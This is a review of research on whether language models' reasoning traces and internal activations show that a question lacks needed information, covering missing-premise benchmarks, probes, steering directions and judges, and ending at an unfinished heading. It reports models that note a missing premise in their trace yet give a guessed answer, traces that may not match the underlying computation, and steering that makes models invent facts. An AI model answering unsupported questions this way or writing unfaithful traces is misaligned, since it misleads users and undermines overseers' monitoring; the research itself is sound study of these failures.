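# Do reasoning traces reveal when a model knows a question is underdetermined?

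## Underdetermined questions, reasoning traces and what counts as knowing

A question is underdetermined when the information given does not fix exactly one answer. Users of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, ask such a question whenever they leave out a number, a date or a condition that the answer depends on. Many current models write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. The trace often contains a remark that something is missing, but the model may still give a definite answer. Since 2025, researchers have studied how often this mismatch happens, whether the remark reflects anything in the model's internal computation, and whether developers can use it to catch or prevent unsupported answers.

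Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, give a small example, adapted from a standard set of grade-school word problems called GSM8K. James runs 3 sprints 3 times a week, at 60 metres a sprint. How many metres does he run in a week? The answer is 3 × 3 × 60 = 540. Delete the sentence about the 60 metres and the total becomes 9d metres, where d is the length of a sprint, and nothing in the text fixes d. A model given the shortened problem might produce any of these:

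- a guess: "James runs 900 metres a week" (the model has supplied a 100-metre sprint of its own)
- a conditional answer: "9d metres, where d is the length of one sprint"
- a request: "How long is each sprint?"
- an abstention: "The problem doesn't give the length of a sprint, so I can't work out the total."

Most studies use "abstention" to cover requests for the missing information as well as plain abstentions, since both avoid committing to an unsupported number. In *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) distinguish five responses. They score a request at 1.0, a formula such as "9d metres" at 0.6, a plain abstention at 0.3, a definite number with its assumption stated ("assuming 100-metre sprints, 900 metres") at −0.3, and a silent guess at −1.0. They present these scores as an order of preference, not as measurements. The order is open to dispute, since a formula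 is probably worth more than a request when the user can't reply.

### What makes a question underdetermined

Fan and colleagues also supply the definition that much of the later work reuses. Let P be a set of premises and Q a question, and let F(P, Q) be the set of answers to Q that the premises logically entail. Take away one premise and call the remainder P′. The pair (P′, Q) is a missing-premise problem if and only if

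|F(P, Q)| = 1 and |F(P′, Q)| ≠ 1.

With all the facts about James, F contains only 540. Removing the sprint length leaves F empty because the premises no longer entail a number.

The definition only works if the question demands a number. The remaining premises entail that James runs 9d metres, and if that formula counted as an answer, F would still have one member and nothing would be missing. For two of their four datasets, Fan and colleagues told their automatic grader to count a formula with variables as an answer, and therefore as a failure to abstain. Tong and colleagues reward the same formula, so a model that habitually writes "9d metres" would get opposite marks in the two studies.

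Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information*, keep the test |F| ≠ 1 but drop the requirement that the question be derived from a well-posed original. Their definition therefore also covers questions that never had a single answer.

Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, reach a similar definition through constraint satisfaction. They describe a problem by its variables, their possible values, the equations that link them, the values already given, and a target. The problem is underspecified when the target's value does not follow from the rest. For James, the target is y = a × b × d, with a = 3 and b = 3 given and d missing. Because knowing d would be enough to determine y, they would call the problem "1-sufficient", and it has a single correct follow-up question. The formalism excludes semantic ambiguity,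 where the wording allows several readings, each with its own answer.

Several other defects in a question can lead to the answer "I don't know", and they call for different remedies. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) sorts them into six scenarios. In its leading example of missing context, a dog owner asks how much prednisone to give at 5 mg per kilogram without stating the dog's weight. When intent is unclear, the gap is in the question itself rather than its background, as when someone asks about a law without saying which country they mean. A question with a false premise ("Do leopards with wings fly faster than birds?") needs correction, and more information would not help. Some questions have no agreed answer however much detail the user adds. The last two scenarios are subjective questions and questions about events more recent than the model's training data.

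An underdetermined question is different from one that a model lacks the ability or knowledge to answer. An olympiad problem that a small model can't solve still has exactly one answer. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) call the first case data uncertainty and the second model uncertainty, which they define as the answerable questions a particular model gets wrong. A model should respond to data uncertainty by asking the user a question, and to model uncertainty by using a calculator or a search engine. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) finds that ordinary confidence measures rank correct answers highest but barely separate wrong answers to answerable questions from answers to unanswerable ones.

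 A low confidence score is therefore weak evidence that a premise is missing.

### Traces, activations and judges

A language model generates text one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long stretch of working before giving the user a final answer. The training is usually reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples of reasoning models. The working is called the reasoning trace, or chain of thought. Researchers use the term "detection" when the trace contains a statement that information is missing or ambiguous. A trace may not match the computation that produced the answer, and the degree to which it does is called its faithfulness.

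As a model processes each token, each of its layers computes a long list of numbers, called activations or hidden states. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict one property from them. In the simplest case, it multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds the results, and labels the question "answerable" if the total is above a threshold and "underdetermined" if it is below. The weights define a direction in activation space. Steering means adding that direction to the activations, or removing it, while the model runs, to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Without such an intervention, a successful probe shows that the information is present in the activations but not that the model uses it.

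A judge is a language model that labels text, for example as "abstains" or "answers". Studies rely on judges because keyword matching can't catch all the ways people and models express doubt. A monitor is a system that reads traces, answers or activations while a model is in use and flags outputs for attention.

### Three senses of "the model knows"

"The model knows the question is underdetermined" can mean that its activations distinguish the question from an answerable one, that its trace states the problem, or that its final answer accounts for the problem. One of these can be true without the others. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (2026) cites a related case in which researchers trained a classifier to predict from a model's hidden states whether it needed a tool. The classifier scored 0.89 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, well above what the model's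 written reasoning achieved. This shows that activations and trace can diverge, but not that they do so on underdetermined questions, because needing a tool is different from lacking a premise.

| Case | Activations | Trace | Final answer | Where a monitor could find a signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubt written and acted on | Distinguish the question | "No sprint length is given" | Asks for the length | No flag needed |
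| Doubt written and ignored | Distinguish the question | "No sprint length is given; assume 100 metres" | 900 metres | Trace or activations |
| Decodable but unwritten | Distinguish the question | 3 × 3 × 100, without comment | 900 metres | Activations only |
| Absent | Do not distinguish it | 3 × 3 × 100, without comment | 900 metres | None of these |

The table leaves out some combinations, such as a model that abstains with no doubt in its trace. The timing of a probe also matters, because once the trace contains the words "no sprint length is given", later activations will carry that fact just because the model has processed those words. Only a reading taken before the remark can show that the activations already held the distinction.

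Gu and colleagues report how often the trace detects the problem and how often the final answer abstains, and they call the difference the detection-to-abstention gap. They also report Abstention@Detection, which is how often the model abstains when its trace has detected the problem. This conditional rate shows failures that the gap can hide. Suppose 80 of 100 traces detect a missing premise and 60 final answers abstain, a gap of 20 points. If 10 of those abstentions came without any written detection, then only 50 of the 80 detections led to abstention, and the model answered the other 30 questions despite having detected the problem.

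A model can also abstain correctly without identifying what is missing. *Abstain-R1* (2026) uses the problem "cos(arctan(x)) = x; find x² + y", which never defines y. The equation gives x² = (√5 − 1)/2, so the best available answer is (√5 − 1)/2 + y. A model that declines to answer but asks for some inessential detail about x would still get full credit under most scoring schemes.

### How researchers make the questions

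Researchers make most underdetermined test questions by altering ordinary ones. Fan and colleagues built four datasets this way. They removed one numerical condition at random from each of 582 GSM8K problems, then checked by hand that the problem could no longer be solved. For 58 harder competition problems, they chose which premise to remove. They made another 300 by swapping the questions between elementary problems, so that, for example, a story about Paco's cookies ends by asking how many pencils "she" has. The last 50 are formulas with undefined variables, such as ln(a + b). The GSM8K and competition datasets also include the original problems, so researchers can compare a model's behaviour on two nearly identical texts.

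Song, Shi and Zhao (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, automated the damage. They had OpenAI's o3-mini model rewrite competition problems into a dataset called SUM, using whichever of five alterations suited the problem:

- deleting key information
- making key information ambiguous (the set {1, 2, …, 2015} becomes "some positive integers")
- imposing unrealistic conditions
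- asking about an object the problem never mentions
- deleting the question itself

They also appended an instruction to reply "I don't know" where appropriate and counted only that phrase as a refusal. Under that rule, both "9d metres" and "How long is each sprint?" would score zero.

AbstentionBench contains 20 datasets with more than 35,000 prompts, some answerable and some not. Kirichenko and colleagues reviewed 82 candidate datasets, kept 16 general ones, added a set of unanswerable maths problems, and made three more from existing maths and science tests. For those three, a script deletes everything before the final question. Applied to the James problem, it would leave only "How many total meters does he run a week?", with no mention of James or his sprints. Missing context like this is much easier to spot than a single missing number, so abstention rates on the two kinds of question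 are not directly comparable.

For the grade-school problems in *QuestBench*, annotators first solved each problem and discarded any they found ambiguous or answered differently from the key. They translated the rest into equations, a program checked that the equations gave the right answer, and the team then withheld one necessary value. The benchmark also includes logic and planning problems built on the same principle. Models must choose the right follow-up question from a list that includes "No questions needed". Because this format hints that something may be missing, the benchmark tests whether a model can locate a gap, which is easier than noticing one unprompted.

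### Weak points in the labels and the judges

Some of the damaged questions still have answers. Two of SUM's authors reviewed 300 random samples and found that 86.93% of o3-mini's rewrites were correct, against 66.78% for GPT-4o. At o3-mini's rate, about one SUM item in eight carries a wrong label. The two reviewers agreed only moderately, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.519 (0 is chance, 1 is perfect). One published example is hard to judge. The original question asks what angle the hands of a clock form at 2:15. The rewrite states that they form an angle and asks, "What is the previous angle?" A charitable reader would take this as the angle just mentioned and answer 22.5 degrees.

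Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training*, audited the AbstentionBench labels by finding items where four of their own models all contradicted the label in the same way. The rate was 32.6% for a set of moral dilemmas and 32.5% for a medical set, but 0.9% for the GSM8K variant. In one medical item, the label requires abstention even though the shortened question is still which operation removes the entire breast, and mastectomy is still an option. The moral dilemmas are faulty because the prompt allows only "A" or "B" as a reply, so a model can abstain only by disobeying it. The auditors acknowledge that these rates indicate possible label errors, not confirmed ones. Four models trained in similar ways can share a mistake, and answering when they should abstain is the mistake the benchmark is designed to detect. Still, the low rate for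 the GSM8K variant is some reassurance about the maths items, which provide most of the evidence on reasoning traces.

People do not find these questions trivial either. In *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026) asked participants to mark 24 questions as answerable or "not definitively answerable" and analysed the responses of 83 people. Participants identified the unanswerable questions at a rate better than chance, but in maths they were less accurate on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. They had also seen examples of both kinds beforehand, so they knew some questions might be unanswerable, which models are not told in most tests.

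As the judge, Kirichenko and colleagues used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which agreed with human labels 88% of the time. They annotated 300 responses and kept half for the final test, so sampling error alone gives a range of about 83% to 93%. The responses came from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, which are not reasoning models, and covered the general datasets but not the maths ones. The judge's prompt also included the correct abstention label for each question, with a caution that it might be noisy, and seeing the label could have biased the verdicts towards it.

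The judge's published precision (0.86) and recall (0.83) imply that it missed about 17% of real abstentions and misclassified roughly 9% of real answers as abstentions. If those rates held everywhere, a model that truly abstained on 60% of underdetermined questions would score about 53%, and one that abstained on 20% would score about 24%, so a 40-point difference would shrink to about 30. Errors of this kind are more likely to hide a difference between models than to create one, unless the judge errs differently on the answers of reasoning models, which the validation did not test.

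Newer judges do better on narrower tasks. The judge in *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved documents, matched the majority human label on 96% of 70 responses. Most disagreements were over responses that first abstained and then denied the question's premise. The human annotators agreed with one another less than the judge agreed with them, so part of the remaining error comes from ambiguity about what counts as abstention.

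## How a model's activations separate answerable from underdetermined questions

Researchers looked for signs of answerability in activations before reasoning models existed. In *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that makes up an answer still represents in its activations that the question has none. They tested Flan-T5 (11 billion parameters), Flan-UL2 (20 billion) and OPT-IML (30 billion) on reading comprehension, using questions about a passage that may not contain the answer. The unanswerable questions in SQuAD 2.0 were plausible ones that people had written so that the passage wouldn't answer them. For Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, the team paired each unanswerable question with the most similar paragraph that didn't answer it. For MuSiQue, whose questions need facts from several paragraphs,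 they replaced some of the necessary paragraphs.

The first experiment changed only the prompt. The models answered nearly every question when given a plain prompt, but abstained far more often when the prompt included a hint that the question might be unanswerable and a reply to use if it was. The table gives F1 scores for spotting unanswerable questions, which combine precision (the share of abstentions that were correct) with recall (the share of unanswerable questions that drew an abstention). Each range covers the three models. The second column gives the score for calling every question unanswerable, which is determined by the proportion of unanswerable questions in each test set.

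| Dataset | Always "unanswerable" | Plain prompt | Prompt with hint | Probe, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 66.7 | 37.3–46.3 | 85.4–92.3 | 82.8–90.4 |
| Natural Questions | 81.6 | 5.7–21.8 | 83.9–85.6 | 85.5–87.3 |
| MuSiQue | 57.4 | 6.8–17.1 | 54.1–74.7 | 75.5–78.3 |

The hint had a price: F1 on the answerable questions fell by 8.3% on average.

The last column comes from a linear probe. Slobodkin and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish 400 answerable from 400 unanswerable questions per dataset, using the last-layer activations at the first generated token. The same classifier trained on the first layer, where the activations carry no context yet, scored below 50 throughout. Adding the hint to the prompt barely changed the probe's score in most cases, although it changed the models' answers substantially. The models therefore seem to have had much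 the same information under both prompts but used it only when told that they could. The Natural Questions result is weaker than it looks, since a rule that ignores the question scores 81.6.

Slobodkin and colleagues also found abstentions among the models' lower-ranked answers. Beam search, a common way of generating text, keeps the k most probable continuations at each step and outputs the best one at the end. The team counted a model as abstaining if any of the k final candidates was an abstention. For Flan-UL2 on SQuAD, with k = 3, this raised F1 from 50.1 to 65.4.

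In their last experiment, they erased the answerability signal from Flan-UL2's activations at the first generation step, using a method that makes the smallest change after which no linear classifier can recover answerability. F1 fell from 50.1 to 31.2, and from 65.4 to 32.7 when they counted abstentions anywhere in the beam. Exact-match accuracy on answerable questions also fell, from 87.1% to 82.0%, so the erasure did some wider damage. They applied it to the last layer, which feeds directly into the choice of the next word, so part of what they erased may have been the preference for starting an abstention rather than an earlier representation that the answer was missing.

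### A direction from two averages

In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025) replaced the trained probe with a simpler method, which they applied in the middle of the model instead. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT on the same three datasets plus RepLiQA, whose passages describe invented material that the models can't have memorised.

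Chat models wrap the user's message in a fixed template, and a few template tokens come between the end of the message and the start of the reply. At each layer ℓ and each of these token positions p, Lavi and colleagues averaged the activations h over unanswerable questions, averaged them over answerable ones, and subtracted:

v(ℓ, p) = mean of h(ℓ, p) over unanswerable questions − mean of h(ℓ, p) over answerable questions

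A difference-in-means direction is the average activation for unanswerable questions minus the average for answerable ones. If activations had only two numbers, and the averages were (5, 1) for unanswerable questions and (2, 1) for answerable ones, the direction would be (3, 0), because the averages differ only in the first number.

The procedure yields one candidate for every combination of layer and position, and the next step picks one by its effect on the output. The prompt tells the model to reply "unanswerable" when the passage doesn't contain the answer, and both models write that word starting with the token "un". Lavi and colleagues added each candidate to the activations on K held-out questions, half of them answerable, and read off the probability p(un) that the reply would start with that token. They scored each candidate by the average log-odds,

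ψ = (1/K) × Σ [log p(un) − log(1 − p(un))],

and kept the one with the highest score. A rise in p(un) from 1% to 50% on some question moves its term from about −4.6 to 0. The winning layers were all near the middle of the model.

To classify a new question, they take its activations h* at the chosen layer and position and project them onto the direction, scaled to length 1:

φ = h* · v̂*

In the two-number example, v̂* is (1, 0), so a question with activations (4.2, 0.7) has a score φ of 4.2. The method labels a question unanswerable if φ exceeds a threshold set on held-out data.

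When the direction and the test questions came from the same dataset, the direction's F1 ranged from 75.9 to 96.4%. A logistic regression probe did slightly better on average (86.5% against 83.7% for Llama, 87.8% against 82.4% for Gemma). On datasets that neither method had seen, the direction did better, except on MuSiQue. Its recall on unanswerable questions dropped by 7.4% on average, while the probe's dropped by 30.2%. This is probably because logistic regression can put weight on any quirk that separates its training examples, while the direction is a difference of averages and has no weights to tune.

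Some of the direction's remaining performance loss came from the threshold. The direction still separated the two kinds of question on new datasets, but the best threshold changed. Resetting it with labelled examples from the new dataset brought performance to within 2.6% of that of a direction derived from that dataset. Without such examples, anyone using the method on unfamiliar questions would have to accept the larger loss.

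The same directions carried over to some questions without a passage. On SelfAware, which includes philosophical questions and matters of opinion, F1 reached 71 to 79% with a reset threshold. On CREPE, a set of questions with false premises, F1 reached only 59 to 62%. The lower scores on CREPE are roughly what one would expect if a false premise is a different problem from missing information.

Lavi and colleagues also reviewed 100 of the method's mistakes on SQuAD and Natural Questions. They attributed 53 to the direction, 26 to wrong labels, and the rest to bad grammar, a missing document title or an answer that appears in the passage in a different context. The published scores may therefore slightly understate the signal.

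### Ambiguous questions and missing variables

A passage that lacks the answer is only loosely similar to a word problem that lacks a number. Two other studies use questions closer to the James example, which is underdetermined because the question itself leaves out information.

In *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) paired ambiguous questions, such as "Who was the president in 1989?", with clear versions, such as one that names the country. They averaged the activations of three 7- to 8-billion-parameter models over all prompt tokens, before the models generated anything. Linear probes on these averages separated ambiguous from clear questions with 90.7 to 97.1% accuracy. Most of this accuracy came from just one of the thousands of numbers in each vector for Mistral and Gemma, and from three for Llama.

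The signal appeared early, reaching over 90% accuracy by the second layer in Gemma. It could reflect wording or length, since the clear versions contain words that the ambiguous ones lack. The few numbers did affect behaviour, though. On ambiguous questions that the models had always answered, steering only those numbers produced abstention in 12 to 52% of cases, and steering the whole vector did so in 54 to 93%. Reversing the sign turned 17 to 56% of abstentions into direct answers.

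*Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (Heindrich, Torr and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to testing for missing quantities. It trained probes on Gemma 2's activations on SQuAD passages, then tested them on other data, including toy equations such as "n = 17, u = 38, n × t = ", where t has no value. This is the James problem without the story. A probe on layer 31 did well on the equations, but one on layer 20 did considerably worse. The layer-31 probe also did badly on questions about a named person's age, where an answer depends on whether the model has heard of the person. A probe that detects when the text lacks information may therefore not detect when the model doesn't know a fact.

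Heindrich and colleagues mainly tested sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express activations as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features tracked answerability well within one dataset, but a feature chosen on one dataset often failed on another, even when a better feature for that other dataset existed. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) partly explains this. In its experiments, abstention signals for missing information transferred between datasets whose questions were unanswerable for the same reason.

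### Do different reasons to abstain share a direction?

Models also decline to answer for reasons other than underdetermination, so a probe or a steering vector could reflect a general tendency to decline. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) compared three reasons for declining in one small reasoning model, Qwen3-4B, which can write a trace before answering (thinking mode) or skip it.

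Earlier work on refusal had often compared harmful requests from one dataset with harmless ones from another. The two sets differ in style and topic as well as harm, and all of that ends up in the difference of averages. Itai and colleagues instead had another language model, Kimi-K3, build pairs from a shared template in which only one element changes:

- ambiguous question: "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" against "When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out?"
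- unknown entity: "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" (which doesn't exist) against "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?"
- harmful request: a tutorial on picking a front-door lock against a tutorial on drafting a weekly meal plan

They computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 64 pairs of each kind, using the activations at the last token of the question. They then steered one layer at a time on 128 other pairs, adding or subtracting the direction at several strengths, and had a judge label whether each final answer was an abstention. Steering the early layers often reduced the output to repetition, as did steering some layers at the greatest strength. In the middle layers, at half the greatest strength, adding a direction raised abstention and subtracting it lowered abstention for all three kinds of question, except that adding one could not raise abstention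 on harmful requests, which the model already refused every time. Random directions of the same length had no systematic effect.

Directions from the one-element pairs steered the model more strongly than directions from unmatched datasets. The comparison somewhat favours the one-element pairs, because all the test questions were constructed in the same way as those pairs.

A direction derived from one kind of question also changed behaviour on others. Subtracting the ambiguity direction made the model less likely to abstain on unknown entities but did not change its refusals of harmful requests. Before the subtraction, Qwen answered a question about who wrote the national anthem of Pineworth, an invented country, by saying that Pineworth isn't a real nation. Afterwards, it credited the anthem to the novelist Stephen R. Donaldson. The unknown-entity and harmful-request directions each affected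 behaviour in both of the other categories.

Itai and colleagues take these cross-effects as a sign that the directions share a component. Their cosine similarities are consistent with this, although the shared component is small. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. At the most effective layers, it was 0.16 between ambiguity and unknown entities, 0.19 between unknown entities and harm, and 0.09 between ambiguity and harm. Two random directions in a space this large would typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero, so the overlap is real. But with a cosine of 0.16, pushing the activations 16 units along the ambiguity direction moves them only about 2.6 units along the unknown-entity direction. That may be enough to explain the cross-effect, since Itai and colleagues saw noticeable effects from small pushes.

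Other work also finds that different kinds of refusal are partly shared and partly distinct. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares 11 sets of refusals, including refusals of underspecified requests, and finds a distinct activation direction for each. But steering along any of these directions gives a similar trade-off between refusing requests the model should refuse and refusing requests it should answer. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds a dominant direction common to knowledge-based and safety-based refusals, with differences between the two emerging sharply in the final layers.

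In *Dr. No*, Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026) steered models with sparse-autoencoder features only while the models were processing the prompt. For the text-only tests, they chose the features using SUM, Song and colleagues' dataset of damaged maths problems. Those features helped most on other maths questions and much less on MuSiQue, where the model has to notice that a passage is missing a link.

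### With the reasoning trace and without it

Itai and colleagues steered Qwen3-4B layer by layer with the reasoning trace on, then repeated the experiment with it off. This is the most direct evidence on reasoning models in this group of studies. Across layers, the abstention rates in the two modes had an average correlation of 0.94, and the over-abstention rates 0.93. Steering therefore worked at nearly the same layers with or without a trace. The overall level of abstention could still differ between the modes, because a correlation compares only the shapes of the two curves.

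When the model writes a trace, steering can change its content. One test question was "When was the bill introduced to the Pledge of Allegiance?" Without steering, Qwen wrote in its trace that a Senator Robert S. Dole had introduced a bill in 1940, when Dole was in fact a teenager, and gave that year as its answer. With the ambiguity direction added at layer 19, it wrote in the trace that the question was ambiguous because there had been several pieces of legislation, and its answer was a question about which bill the user meant. Subtracting a direction could have the opposite effect. When the prompt was about a no-hitter by the Eco Tough-Guys, an invented baseball team, the unsteered model wrote that it couldn't find such a team. With the unknown-entity direction subtracted, its trace included a league and a date.

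In these examples, steering changed the trace and the answer together, as one would expect if the direction acts before either. But these are a few selected cases, and Itai and colleagues had the judge score only abstention. We therefore don't know how often steering changed the answer without changing the doubt in the trace, or added doubt to the trace that wasn't reflected in the answer.

### Expressed uncertainty and actual uncertainty

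A direction that produces abstention might represent the problem with the question, or it might only control how doubtful the model sounds. Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, show that how doubtful a model sounds can differ from how uncertain it is, at least for factual questions that have an answer.

The study measured the model's actual uncertainty by sampling several answers to the same question, grouping those that meant the same thing, and computing the entropy of the groups, −Σ p log p, where p is the probability of each group. This semantic entropy is 0 if all the answers mean the same thing and log 2, or about 0.69, if they split evenly between two meanings. For expressed uncertainty, a judge rated how much doubt the wording conveyed, so "Hmm, maybe Bournemouth" scores higher than "Bournemouth".

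Semantic entropy, which measures how much a model's answers vary in meaning across tries, was at most moderately correlated with the uncertainty expressed in their wording. For Llama-3.1-8B the correlation was 0.59 on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, 0.38 on Natural Questions and 0.05 on PopQA, a set of questions about entities of varying popularity. Many wrong answers had high semantic entropy but were worded confidently.

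Ji and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction from activations at the last token of the question, subtracting the mean for questions that drew confident answers from the mean for questions that drew doubtful ones. Adding this direction made models from three families sound less certain, and subtracting it made them sound more certain. A direction computed on TriviaQA also worked on the other two datasets. To correct the mismatch between semantic entropy and expressed doubt, they added more of the direction the further a question's semantic entropy exceeded the doubt expressed in the answer. For Llama-3.1-8B, confident wrong answers fell from 32.4% to 22.3% on average, refusals rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and correct answers fell from 48.5% to 46.4%.

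Part of that gain depended little on the direction used. Applying random vectors to the same questions cut confident errors on TriviaQA from 23.3% to 20.1%, while the real direction cut them to 19.0%. The difference was much larger on Natural Questions, where random vectors cut confident errors from 40.2% to 35.2% and the real direction cut them to 26.2%.

Ji and colleagues leave underspecified questions to future work, and semantic entropy would be a poor guide to them. If the sprint length were deleted from the question about James, a model might assume 100 metres every time. Its answers would all be 900, so semantic entropy would be 0 even though the question was underdetermined. The finding still bears on the abstention directions above. If the direction for expressed doubt is partly independent of the model's actual uncertainty, steering a model into abstaining may change only the doubt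 it expresses.

### What steering establishes

When Lavi and colleagues added their direction at full strength, the models abstained on 96.8% of unanswerable questions and 95.2% of answerable ones. Subtracting it cut abstention to 19.4% and 2.0%, respectively. The direction can therefore control whether the model abstains, but at full strength it overrides the information in the passage.

There are two possible explanations for why steering along this direction makes the model abstain on answerable questions. The direction may represent "the passage lacks the answer", so that adding it artificially makes the model behave as if the answer were missing. Or it may be a late step towards saying "unanswerable", whatever the reason. Lavi and colleagues chose the direction for its effect on the word "unanswerable", so the way it was selected doesn't help decide between the two. The projection scores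 support the first explanation, because the same direction separates answerable from unanswerable questions without steering. But they don't settle the matter, because a model that is already leaning towards abstaining on the right questions would produce the same scores.

Itai and colleagues measured how well the two halves of each set of pairs separate in activation space by dividing the distance between their averages by the spread within each half. This ratio peaked at 2.65 for harmful requests and 1.15 for unknown entities, both in the middle layers where steering worked. For ambiguous questions, the ratio showed no notable rise in those layers, yet the ambiguity direction still steered the model. Steering along a direction can evidently be an effective way to control abstention even when the model's own activations differ little along it. Zhang and colleagues' probes did separate ambiguous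 questions well, but they used activations averaged over the whole prompt, while Itai and colleagues used only those at the last token.

To show that a model uses such a signal unprompted, a researcher has to remove the signal the model computed itself and check whether the model abstains less often. Slobodkin and colleagues' erasure experiment comes closest to this test, with the reservation about the last layer. They also plotted the activations in three dimensions and found that the unanswerable questions the model had answered anyway lay between the answerable questions and those it had recognised as unanswerable. That would fit a graded signal that has to pass some level before the model abstains, but the evidence is only a pattern in a plot. Neither result comes from a reasoning model.

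Nearly all these readings are taken before the model writes a trace, from the prompt, the last token of the question, the template tokens after it, or the first token of the reply. These early readings therefore can't reflect doubt written in the trace, whereas probes read inside the trace might, such as those that Tsvilodub and colleagues compared with their own training method. The early readings could still reflect the question's wording, since *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* recovers answerability from surface features as well as from a probe.

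Reading the activations this early also limits what can be detected. The gap in the James problem is visible as soon as the question ends, but it may take several steps of working to see whether a competition problem's conditions fix a single answer. If the signal is weak at the end of such a question, the model could still find the gap later, and the trace is the place to look for it.

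## Whether a probe detects the model's knowledge or features of the question

A probe learns whatever best separates the two groups of questions a researcher trains it on. Removing the sprint length from the James problem shortens the text and eliminates the number 60. A probe that responds to either change will label the problem correctly, whether or not the model has detected that the answer depends on the missing length. Underdetermined questions may also come from a different source than the answerable ones and differ in topic and phrasing, so a program that only counts words could tell the two groups apart.

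*Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (Seo, Lee and Yeo, 2025) raises the broader objection that activations contain both question-side information, which any reader could get from the text, and model-side information, such as whether a particular model has learned a particular fact. For example, if a model is good at science and bad at history, a probe can predict many of its errors from the topic alone.

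By that standard, some answerability tests involve no model-side information. SelfAware, one of the datasets Lavi and colleagues used, labels "Do you like to go to the mountains?" unanswerable regardless of what the answerer knows. Seo and colleagues conclude that sorting such questions takes reading comprehension, not self-awareness.

The same is true of a missing premise, but it matters less there. To see that the shortened James problem has no numerical answer, a reader has to work out which quantities the question requires and check whether the text gives them. If the activations hold the result of that work, the model has detected the gap, even if any careful reader would too. A probe for missing premises therefore has to find more than the length of the text, the count of numbers or the style of a dataset, but it doesn't have to find information that only the model has.

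### Probes on another model's activations

One way to test for private information is to replace a model's activations with another model's. Both models have access to everything in the question's text, but only a model's own activations can show what that model will recall. Ashuach, Ein-Dor and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Masked by Consensus*, using Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on three sets of factual questions and two sets of maths problems. They predicted whether a model would answer correctly, not whether the question was underdetermined.

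For each model, one probe was trained to predict whether the model's answer would be right from its activations at the last token of the question. A second probe was trained to predict whether the first model's answer would be right from another model's activations. Both were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen correct case above a randomly chosen incorrect one (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect).

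On the full test sets, a model's own activations had no general advantage in predicting its success. On factual questions, Gemma's activations predicted its own success slightly better than the alternatives did, by about 0.02. But they were usually also the best predictor of the other models' success, so Gemma probably just represents the questions better.

Ashuach and colleagues suspected that agreement between models obscured a real difference. On about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths problems, two models were both right or both wrong, so if Gemma's activations predict its own success, they usually predict Llama's too. The team therefore tested the unchanged probes only on questions that exactly one model had answered correctly.

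On factual questions, the own-model probe then did better in all nine combinations of model and dataset, closing about 5% of the gap between the best other-model probe and a perfect score. The effect is small, and neither probe predicts much on these questions. For Gemma on the trivia dataset TriviaQA, the published figures imply an average AUROC of about 0.53 with its own activations and 0.50 with another model's, or about 0.56 and 0.48 at the best layer. The other-model probe is also at a disadvantage here, because any sign that the other model will succeed now suggests the wrong prediction. But such a sign can exist only if activations carry information specific to their model, so the result still supports the claim that models have private information about facts. The own-model probe's advantage grew from about a quarter of the way through the network, which would fit a signal that comes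 from retrieving a memory.

On maths problems, no consistent advantage appeared at any depth. The evidence is fairly strong for MATH, a set of competition problems, because each pair of models disagreed on more than 2,500 of them. It is weaker for GSM1K, a set of grade-school problems similar to GSM8K, because no pair disagreed on more than 216.

A further control reduced each question to its nouns and names. On the factual datasets and MATH, probes given only these words kept 54 to 76% of their above-chance performance. A word such as "eigenvalue" is a good hint that a problem is hard. On the grade-school problems in GSM1K, the same probes fell to chance, because a phrase such as "savings account" doesn't indicate which steps a problem requires. A probe that works on these problems must use more than their nouns and names.

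Most missing-premise questions are maths word problems, so these results give little reason to expect a private signal for them. The disagreement test also can't be applied directly, because the James problem lacks a length no matter which model attempts it. Models do differ in how they respond, so a comparable test would have to predict which of two models abstains.

### Cheaper ways to make the same prediction

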